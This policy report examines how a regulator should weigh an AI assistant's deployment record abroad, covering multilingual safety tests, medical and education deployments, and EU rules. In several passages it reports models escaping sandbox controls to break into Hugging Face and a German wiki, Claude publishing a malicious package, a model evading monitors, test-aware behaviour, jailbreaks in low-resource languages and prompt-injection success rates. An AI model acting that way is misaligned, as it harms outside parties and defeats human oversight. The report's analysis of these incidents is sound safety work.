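Developers deal with this partly by carrying evidence over from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues, in part, that experience with the company's earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Salako and colleagues would likewise give an old record some weight. Carrying evidence over seems most reasonable for faults that change little between versions, such as mixing up two drugs with similar names. The case for it is weakest when a model gains a new ability. A model that can't break into computers will have a clean record on break-ins, but that record is no evidence that a successor with the ability won't use it. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that relevant abilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow. METR agreed that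 the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which might no longer be true of the next release.

Replaying old conversations with a new model, as OpenAI has done, avoids the wait but works only for fairly common behaviour. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's forecasts used about 1.3 million conversations and could not cover behaviour rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages would occur about 12,500 times a day.

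Outside reviews are also slow compared with model releases. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) points out that Anthropic's August report covered its models as of 15 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) remarked that a month-old cut-off now seemed like quite a while ago. METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 14 weeks after the cut-off, twice the time Google took to release its four models.

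B could ask the maker not to change the assistant in A until B finishes its review. The record would then describe the product B is judging, but people in A would have to wait longer for repairs. Some repairs are urgent, such as the one OpenAI needed to make on a Sunday night in April 2025.

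## What changes when an AI system moves to other languages, users or workplaces?

Even if the maker left the assistant unchanged while B reviewed it, people in B might write to it in another language, ask it about different things, or use it in places where nobody in A had tried it, such as hospitals. The reweighting formula can correct for these differences only if somebody knows how much each one changes the risk. Experiments now give at least a rough idea of this for a few of them.

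### Languages

Models learn to refuse harmful requests mostly from English examples, so they may not refuse the same requests in other languages. In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little text online, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 helped with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with fewer than 1% in English. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) extends this work to Somali.

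Government AI institutes from eight countries and the European Union later ran a joint test, which Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and *jailbreaks* (attempts to trick a model into bypassing its safeguards). Native speakers judged whether each answer was safe and relevant.

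On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Every language scored within about 10% to 15% of English, a much smaller gap than Yong and colleagues had found, though most of these prompts were less devious than theirs. Jailbreaks remained the weak point, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, English did worse than some other languages, so B can't assume that performance drops by a fixed amount outside English.

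The institutes also had a third model judge the answers, and compared its verdicts with the native speakers'. The two disagreed on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. In the most common kind of disagreement, the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful content, and the AI judge passed it. Developers use similar judges to search their logs, so a company could miss more harms in B than in A even if its models misbehaved equally often in both.

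What counts as harm can also differ among people who speak the same language. Canada's institute translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and customs of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts meant to test malicious use no longer made sense as tests.

Newer models have nearly closed a gap between languages in how often they refuse to answer medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language from each model. GPT-4o refused 2% of the time in Zulu and 1.5% in Swahili, but only 0.44% overall. GPT-5.4 refused about two of its 3,600 questions, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none. However, the gap was small to begin with, and refusal rates don't measure whether the answers are right.

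Large gaps remain in how some open-weight models handle harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) tested four such models in English and five Indian languages, and varied whether the prompt suggested ordinary use or a test. The results for Kannada, a language of southern India, show how much this matters:

| Model | English, ordinary use | Kannada, ordinary use | English, told it is a test | Kannada, told it is a test |
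|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9% | 93.0% | 87.9% | 98.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9% | 63.8% | 91.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9% | 65.8% | 84.4% | 88.4% |

*Share of harmful requests refused*

In ordinary use, Qwen3-32B refused 17 percentage points fewer requests in Kannada than in English. The gap shrank to less than three points when the model was told it was being tested, so a regulator who announced the test would have missed most of the problem. The fourth model, Sarvam-M, was trained by an Indian company for Indian languages. Its refusal rates in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu all fell between 76.9% and 82.4%, which suggests that developers can even out the differences if they try.

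A model can score well on harmful requests by refusing nearly everything, so Gemma's 93% in Kannada doesn't by itself show that it can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In *IndicSafe* (2026), an older Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless requests in Punjabi. A local test therefore needs to include harmless requests too.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, ran a less scripted test in late 2024. More than 350 people in nine Asia-Pacific countries tried to provoke stereotypes from four models, in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* also reports that 86.1% of the incidents took a single prompt. The 70% figure doesn't show that the models were more biased in regional languages, because people may have made about 70% of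 their attempts in those languages. The single-prompt figure is more useful to a regulator, because it means ordinary users could run into the same stereotypes without trying to trick the model.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for private data leaks in finished applications. An official who helped run the work told GovInsider, in *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, that protections which look robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch language, script or slang. A translated test could easily leave out slang, because translators tend to write standard prose.

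B can look for a large gap with a few hundred prompts per language. If 85% of answers are acceptable in A's language and 75% in B's, about 250 prompts in each give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most of the cost is finding native speakers to rewrite the prompts and judge the answers.

### Hospitals and clinics

Medical AI provides more evidence about workplaces, because hospitals can compare its output with a later diagnosis. Two early studies are still the ones usually cited as warnings.

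In the laboratory, Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina was about as accurate as specialists. Beede and colleagues (2020) studied its use in 11 clinics in Thailand. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Some nurses took the photographs in rooms they couldn't make dark, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged people from taking part because that trip might be long and unnecessary.

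The software was designed to reject blurred pictures. An accuracy figure based only on the images it accepted would have looked fine, even though a fifth of all images produced no result.

The second warning concerns an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic built the alert into its records software, which many American hospitals use, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The alert gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected from guessing. At the threshold the hospital used, the alert missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it went off in 18% of all stays.

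Part of the difference may come from definitions, since Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. A later study found that scores ranged from 55% to 73% even among nine American hospitals with the same owner. Years of use before the Michigan study had not exposed the problem, because a doctor who finds sepsis without an alert has little reason to report a software fault. Epic has since changed the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

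More recent studies are larger and generally more encouraging. In a later Thai trial, after the clinics had changed their procedures, Google's eye system caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the specialists who checked the same images. In India, where the system had screened more than 600,000 people, Brant and colleagues (2025) had experts regrade the photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. The system had caught about 97% of the most severe cases. Some of the researchers worked at Google, but their method is worth copying because they had to recheck fewer than 1% of patients to measure the detection rate.

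Korom and colleagues (2025) studied a tool built on GPT-4o that checked clinicians' notes during 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, helped run the study. Reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better was 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. At first, clinicians left many of the tool's most serious warnings unresolved, but this became less common once managers coached them and tracked their responses. A clinic that bought the same software without the coaching might see little of the reduction in errors.

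The final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, appeared in January 2026. Among more than 100,000 women, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 between screenings when AI had helped read the scans and 1.76 when it had not. The difference could be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the AI caused radiologists to miss many more cancers. The trial used one AI system with one type of X-ray machine in one country. A hospital with different machines would have good evidence about the software but little about how well it works on local images, roughly as the Thai clinics did in 2018.

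Since 2021, researchers have shown that medical AI can stay accurate across dozens of sites. In the eye clinics and in Nairobi, this required local changes as well as good software, so another hospital would need to know what those changes were before relying on the results.

### Schools and a university

Three trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 had very different results. They measured learning, not safety, so B can't use them to judge whether its assistant is dangerous. But they show that knowing a system is an AI tutor is little help in predicting what will happen in a particular classroom.

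| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Google's Gemini tutor | Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo | Tutor built into courses |
| Setting | Teacher-led use for eight weeks | 18 middle schools over two years, in daily remedial maths sessions | Courses taught by 30 instructors |
| Result | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | Small gains | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

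A rise of 0.26 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 60th percentile, and a fall of 0.37 would move the same student to about the 36th. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) equates the gain with more than a year of typical progress, though stronger students benefited most.

In Tennessee, Oreopoulos and Low set an AI tutor to coach students instead of giving answers (*One Click Away*). The gains were about the same as those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor, probably because students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sections of the same university course with and without access to an AI tutor.

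These three results can't show whether having teachers lead the sessions in Sierra Leone made the difference, because the trials also differed in the tool, the students' ages, the length of the trial and the measure of success. A trial could test the effect of teachers by giving the same tutor to similar classes, with and without a teacher leading.

The Tennessee result also shows why exposure matters. Two years without harm in 18 schools would mean very little if students had hardly talked to the tutor, so B should ask for the number of conversations per student.

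More trials have not made the results easy to apply elsewhere. Stanford's AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) covers 52 papers that tried to measure the effects of AI in education, up from 20 in March. It still warns against generalising broadly across American schools, even though five of the new studies took place there.

### Utah's acne pilot

Utah has tried to limit the risk of a new setting by starting small. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. Patients upload photos of their faces and answer questions, and the system chooses from a list of approved treatments. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne.

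Utah's pilot of AI-issued prescriptions loosens supervision in three stages, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). In the first stage, a doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out. In the second, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. In the third, doctors check a weekly sample. The second stage covers about the next 500 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, though another account ends it at the 500th patient overall. Patients also check in weekly, and the company reports monthly to the state on how many people it has treated and their outcomes.

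Suppose that 600 patients complete the first two stages and none comes to serious harm. If the check-ins and reviews catch every case, the rule of three puts the risk below 0.5%. That rules out a common serious harm, but one that affects one patient in 1,000 would have a better than even chance of not appearing. In the third stage, exposure should grow faster while doctors review a smaller share of it, so the record will depend more on what patients report.

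Nolla says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in earlier real-world cases. That figure doesn't show how serious the remaining disagreements were, or how often two clinicians would agree with each other. Utah has given more detail about an older pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. After five months, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic. But according to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other, the AI tended to be overcautious, and most disagreements carried only mild risk. The state has also brought in outside evaluators.

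In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Around then, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents, but also no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found ways someone might abuse the system. The state involved board members in planning the acne pilot.

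If Nolla applied to another state next autumn, that state would have no approval to recognise, because Utah only waives some of its rules temporarily for these companies. The Utah Department of Commerce says a pilot agreement is not "an endorsement or approval" of the technology. A state also can't waive federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission.

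The second state could still use the data if its patients were similar enough. Acne and the irritation that treatments cause can look different on dark skin, and fewer than 2% of Utahns are Black. A random sample of 600 Utah patients would include about ten Black patients. Georgia, where about a third of the population is Black, would learn little from Utah about how well the system reads those patients' photographs. Georgia could reasonably ask doctors to approve prescriptions in advance for patients with darker skin and move faster with the rest. This resembles the bridging study in ICH E5, but it focuses on the patients that Utah's data had few of.

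Nolla also has clinicians on call around the clock, who take over when a treatment isn't working or a patient needs pills. If the Utah pilot goes well, they will be part of the reason patients stayed safe, so a state that allowed the app without equivalent cover would be testing a different service. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, but even a long record with adults would provide little evidence about how safe the app is for younger patients.

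### Cheap local tests

Investigating most of these differences doesn't require a new clinical trial. For instance, a hospital could have run the sepsis alert on past patients' records before any doctor saw it. About 1,500 hospital stays in Michigan would have included 100 cases of sepsis, enough to estimate that the alert caught between roughly 24% and 43% of cases. That estimate is imprecise, but it would have given any hospital enough reason to hesitate.

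Like bridging studies, the tests below can reveal common failures but are too small to measure rare harms.

| Difference at home | Evidence that it matters | Cheapest local test |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Qwen3-32B refused 81% of harmful requests in English and 64% in Kannada (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*) | Native speakers write about 250 prompts, some harmless, that look like ordinary use, and compare the answers with those in the original language |
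| Monitoring in another language | An AI judge disagreed with people on 19% of Japanese answers (Vij and colleagues) | Native speakers recheck 200 answers that the maker's monitor has passed |
| Law and custom | Some Cantonese test prompts stopped making sense under Canadian law (Vij and colleagues) | A local lawyer and a few local users go through the maker's test questions |
| Equipment and rooms | Google's eye system rejected 21% of images in Thai clinics (Beede and colleagues) | Staff photograph 100 patients with their own cameras in their usual rooms |
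| Patients and record-keeping | Epic's sepsis alert scored 63% in Michigan, against the 76% or more Epic had reported (Wong and colleagues) | Run the system silently on 1,500 past hospital stays |
| Staff habits | Nairobi clinicians resolved more warnings after coaching (Korom and colleagues) | Watch one clinic use the tool for two weeks and count ignored warnings |
| Amount of use | Tennessee students seldom used their tutor (*One Click Away*) | Count conversations per student in a few classes for a month |
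| Backup care | Nolla passes difficult cases to clinicians (KSL) | Send in 20 mock patients who need a doctor and time the response |

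## Which dangers can an earlier release elsewhere fail to reveal?

Some dangers would be missing from country A's record even if the maker had logged every conversation and people in country B used the assistant exactly as people in A do. They include disasters too rare to have happened yet, attacks on people who never used the assistant, harms that build up slowly, misuse that attackers are still learning to carry out, and misbehaviour that depends on whether a model seems to be under test. B's inexpensive local tests would mostly miss them too.

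### Disasters that have not happened yet

Help with a biological weapon is the usual example of a danger that an earlier release can fail to reveal. If the assistant would enable one successful attack every ten years on average, there would still be a 93% chance of no attack in its first nine months. If B's regulator had started with a 10% suspicion that the assistant was this dangerous, nine months without an attack should lower that only to about 9.3%. By the rule of three, the same record rules out only rates above four attacks a year. Ruling out a rate above one a decade would take 30 years without an attack.

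Five billion conversations provide little evidence about the risk of weapons misuse, because nearly all of them come from people with no interest in weapons. The relevant number is how many people are seriously trying to build a weapon with the assistant's help, which may be a few dozen or none. An attacker would also need time to obtain materials and make the weapon, so the attack could come long after B decides.

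Developers take precautions before an attack happens. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company treats all three GPT-5.6 models as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its own safety rules, and has added safeguards to match. B could likewise ask what the assistant can do and how well its filters work.

Aviation authorities gauge the risk of rare disasters by counting a more common event, the shutdown of a single engine. The closest equivalent for an AI model may be how often a tester's request for help with a weapon gets past the filters. That rate is worth measuring, but while engineers know how one engine failure can lead to a crash, nobody has a reliable way to estimate the number of attacks from how often filters fail.

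### Harms that cross borders

A drug's harms fall on the people who take it, but a criminal in A can use the assistant to defraud people in B or look for weaknesses in B's banks. B has therefore been exposed to some of the assistant's dangers since it launched in A.

Some regulators already act on this. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only a limited release to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security holes. Singapore's financial regulator still urged banks to fix their weaknesses, South Korean agencies met to discuss the risk, and Australian authorities told lenders to be vigilant (Insurance Journal, 2026). Within days of the release, Anthropic was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had got around the limits by gaining access through an outside supplier's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*).

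A model can harm outsiders before its release. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this activity to a research model that the company had never planned to release. OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki and posted more than 18,000 messages there (Benton, *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, 2026). In one of three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude uploaded a malicious software package to a public site. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real computer systems downloaded and ran it (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026).

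This makes it harder to measure the effect of the launch. If online fraud rose by 10% in both countries after the assistant appeared in A, a comparison between them would show no effect. B would have to compare its own figures before and after, and many other things could have changed in the meantime.

Refusing approval would spare most people in B from bad advice on drug doses, but it would do little about fraud committed from A. It might also keep B's banks from using the assistant to find their own weaknesses. Approval could still add to the danger, for instance by giving local criminals easier access. B therefore needs to estimate how much *extra* risk approval would bring, which may be much less than the total risk from the assistant.

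### Slow harms

A harm that takes years to develop can't appear in a nine-month record, and one that affects each person only slightly may never produce a complaint. Covert political persuasion is a common worry, because a company could secretly instruct its chatbot to favour one side. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such persuasion on 3,160 American voters with a chatbot platform they had built.

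Everyone spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. The researchers then divided people at random. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view on a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an unmodified chatbot during those weeks, and some of them then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds.

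Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would shift it by about 21 points. Weekly surveys gave no clear sign that the covert effect was growing.

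These results count against the more alarming predictions. The researchers chose an issue on which people's views should be easy to change. After five weeks, they added an economic news story and topic suggestions to create more openings to discuss basic income, but it still never came up for 40% of the covert group. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings heard over twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The covert group also rated the chatbot as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

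Although the experiment lasted eight weeks, basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person on average, so it is a better guide to occasional hints than to years of steady pressure. Velez and colleagues also did not train a model to be persuasive, as a company could. Their participants knew they were in a study and might have been on their guard.

A record of use would almost certainly not reveal an effect this small. The researchers had a randomly chosen comparison group and more than 2,500 completed final surveys, and could still barely distinguish the effect from zero. In A, a 1-point shift among 20 million users would mean 200,000 people, but public opinion often moves by more than a point for other reasons. Looking for the cause would be easier. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes, so B could ask it the same questions every week and check whether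 its answers start to lean one way.

Other slow harms leave no such text to check. If doctors gradually lost skills because they relied on the assistant, someone would have to test doctors over several years to detect it. B's doctors could serve as a comparison group during the delay between the two launches, provided that somebody had tested doctors in both countries before the launch in A.

### Misuse that grows

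The rule of three assumes that the risk stays constant, but the risk of misuse can grow as attackers experiment, keep what works and share it. If misuse caused an average of 0.05 serious incidents in the first month, and that monthly average then doubled every month, there would be a 95% chance of no serious incidents in the first month. The expected total by the end of the ninth month would be about 26.

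OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives some idea of how much an attacker's persistence matters. The security company Gray Swan tested whether instructions hidden in outside material could make the model steal data or spend money without permission. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance, that would be about 0.6% per attempt, and an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once. Some scenarios are probably much easier than others, so extra attempts may help less than this suggests. But the attacks dated from the first half of 2026, before Astra's release in September allowed outsiders to study it and adapt.

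The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% also shows that defenders learn. OpenAI checks new models against tricks that worked on older ones, and a company that runs its own service can block a new trick for all its users at once, which it can't do for a model that people have downloaded. Misuse may therefore fall after the first month as well as rise, so B should ask for monthly figures and give the most weight to recent ones. It should also ask whether attackers in A had much to gain. If the assistant can make bank payments in B but could not in A, serious attempts may begin only after B approves it.

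### Models that recognise a test

Some models often reason about whether they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI models, found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

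Models seem to show awareness of being tested much less often in real work. When OpenAI had Astra redo part of its employees' past coding tasks in a simulation, 9.6% of the attempts showed this awareness, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The comparison is rough because several models produced the original traffic. Still, if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, nine months of ordinary conversations in A may be better evidence than any test that B could run.

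It is less clear how much this awareness changes behaviour. Qwen3-32B refused more harmful requests when researchers told it that it was being tested. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol when OpenAI excluded the coding tasks in which either model had mentioned a test, so awareness doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Google's Gemini models have sometimes taken undesired actions even while reasoning that the situation was contrived, typically because they treated it as a puzzle or a simulation without consequences.

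A model can also wrongly believe that it is in a simulation. Before Claude uploaded the malicious package, it reasoned that doing so on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The mistake was understandable, since Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it caused real damage.

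Real use loses its advantage if the model can tell that the company is watching. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's outside work that involves tools, and found that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers instructed it to. If a model did this without being instructed, B would see a record with no incidents.

Ordinary use may also give a model no opportunity to misbehave. An assistant that only drafted emails in A, for example, never had an administrator's password to misuse. Testers can create such opportunities, as the UK AI Security Institute did when it gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, and in two of 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet. Astra often considered that the environment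 might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this affected its actions. Even so, the exercises revealed a possible danger that B would never find by reviewing how the assistant drafted emails in A.

### What other countries have learned from accidents

Real use has also exposed faults that tests missed. A version of GPT-4o that flattered users passed OpenAI's checks, but the company withdrew it within days of its release. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, an episode cited by Velez and colleagues. Deployment experience can also improve the tests, and OpenAI builds some of its own from real conversations that earlier models handled badly.

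The agent incidents of 2026 helped people far from where they happened. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own transcripts and soon found break-ins dating back to April. The first two victims it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

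After OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, from Singapore's technology regulator IMDA, recommends that local companies log every action an agent takes. It also suggests keeping a model on their own computers for investigations, because the safety filters on commercial models had stopped Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack. A British regulator said it was monitoring developments, and the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents*). The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. It was still assessing their replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's (2026) *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes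 loom*.

These incidents are not strictly deployment experience. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, the ones that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disclosed in July and August all happened in tests with reduced safeguards or permissive conditions, not in ordinary commercial use. They are good evidence of what models can do when controls fail, but B can't use them to estimate how often a customer's assistant would break into something.

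Singapore could learn from the incident only because OpenAI had made it public. OpenAI had not yet disclosed the German wiki takeover. No American law required the company to disclose such incidents, although the EU's AI Act may, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why a recorded harm counts for more than a clean record

A calculation shows why harm in A would be strong evidence of danger, while its absence would be weaker evidence of safety. Suppose B thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant causes a certain kind of serious injury, at an average of five cases in nine months, and a 50% chance that it causes none. Suppose also a 1% chance that A wrongly blames the assistant for an injury. The table gives B's probability that the assistant is dangerous after seeing A's record.

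| | A detects one injury in ten | A detects every injury |
|---|---|---|
| No injuries recorded | 38% | Under 1% |
| At least one injury recorded | 98% | 99% |

If A detects one injury in ten, a dangerous assistant would still have a clean record about 60% of the time, so a clean record is only weak evidence of safety. A single recorded injury is nearly conclusive evidence of danger, because a harmless assistant would almost never have one. If A detects every injury, a clean record and a recorded injury are about equally strong evidence. Better detection would not make a clean record strong evidence about biological weapons. At one attack a decade, the average over nine months is 0.075 attacks, compared with five injuries, so there would usually be nothing to detect.

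Before treating a recorded harm as strong evidence against the assistant, B has to establish that the assistant caused it and that the version on offer could do the same. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents. If so, those incidents are weaker evidence against the products it sells.

A product with millions of users will also probably injure somebody eventually, so B still has to estimate how often it causes injuries and judge whether the benefits outweigh them. For example, the FDA approved colchicine despite the deaths linked to it.

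## What weight do AI rules give to earlier release abroad, and should they give more?

B's regulator would find little in today's AI rules about how to weigh the assistant's nine months in A. The EU's rules come closest, because they cover when a new model is similar enough to an older one to need fewer checks. They give weight to an assessment of the older model, or to the date it went on sale in Europe, but not to how many people have used it.

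### Safe reference models in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral. It lists xAI as having signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek are not on the list.

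*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) defines a *safe reference model* as an older model that a company can compare a new one to. The status is specific to each systemic risk, so a model can be a reference for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons.

An older model can qualify if it went on sale in the EU before the code appeared. Otherwise, it must have gone through the code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, must have received the report. In both cases the company must know the model well, which is presumed for its own models. For anyone else's, it needs everything required to do the full assessment itself, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces). There must also be no other reasonable grounds to think the risk unacceptable.

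The new model is then "similarly safe or safer" if it passes three tests:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of ability, apart from small increases that don't materially raise the risk. Higher scores count against it because a more capable model could do more damage.
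- The company knows of no difference, for instance in the model's design, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably make the risk materially greater, and has no other grounds to think that the risk has grown.

A model that passes escapes several duties:

| Stage | What the company no longer has to do |
|---|---|
| Before release | Have independent outsiders evaluate the model |
| After release | Give outside evaluators free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards |
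| Reports to the AI Office | Update the report on a top model at least every six months, if the model passes for every systemic risk |
| Publication | Publish a summary of the model's safety report |

The company must still assess the model itself, monitor it, report serious incidents and justify the comparison to the AI Office. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

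The exemptions remove the outside checks most likely to show that the comparison was wrong. The third test covers only differences the company knows about, and a company can miss one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o's flattery. The code does not list flattery as a systemic risk, but it does list manipulation, and a company could also miss a model's greater tendency to manipulate people.

Release abroad doesn't make a model a reference, because the European Commission's *Article 3* defines "placing on the market" as first making a model available on the Union market. A model that ten million Americans had used before July 2025 would not qualify by date if Europeans couldn't get it, while one that went on sale in the EU the day before the code appeared could qualify with hardly any users. Since a day on sale is no evidence of safety, the date seems meant to spare older models a late assessment.

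Experience in A could still inform the assessment of B's assistant if B followed the same code. When a company lists a model's risks, it must consider what it knows about that model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also tell the AI Office how people have used the model, and check police reports, news stories and incident databases. None of these duties is limited to events in the EU. But the code does not specify how much a clean record should count, while a serious incident anywhere can require the company to redo its report. This difference makes sense for rare disasters, which a clean record can't rule out. But for common harms that users notice, a well-monitored record should count for more than it does under the code.

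The code also lists gradual release as an example of a safeguard. A company can admit vetted users first and let in more people as monitoring results come in, as Utah does when it loosens supervision of its acne pilot in stages. Launching in one country first is a cruder version of this, because living there doesn't make someone a careful user or a reliable reporter of faults.

### Foreign assessors and British medical devices

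The AI Act has separate rules for *high-risk* systems, such as some medical software. An independent body must check some of these products. Article 39 of the act (unrelated to the Article 39 that Tesla used in the vehicle regulation) allows bodies outside the EU to do these checks. Their country must have an agreement with the EU, and they must meet the EU's requirements for such bodies or an equivalent standard. The EU amended the act in 2026 but did not change this article.

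Under a mutual recognition agreement, a Japanese body could check software against European rules, just as German laboratories test routers against American ones. *Recital 127* urges the European Commission to pursue such agreements with other countries, but the Commission doesn't seem to have concluded one for AI. An agreement would let the EU accept a foreign assessor's work, but it would give no new status to a product's record of use in Japan.

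Britain plans to go further for medical devices, including AI software. In October 2026 the government confirmed that it would accept EU-approved devices for the long term. More than 90% of the devices registered in Britain carry the EU's CE mark, according to Healthcare Today's *Government confirms indefinite recognition of CE-marked medical devices* (2026). Under a timetable from the British regulator, the MHRA (2026), acceptance would otherwise have ended in 2028 or 2030, depending on which EU law a device was approved under. These devices need no further British review before sale, although Parliament still has to pass the legislation (EconoTimes' *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices* (2026)).

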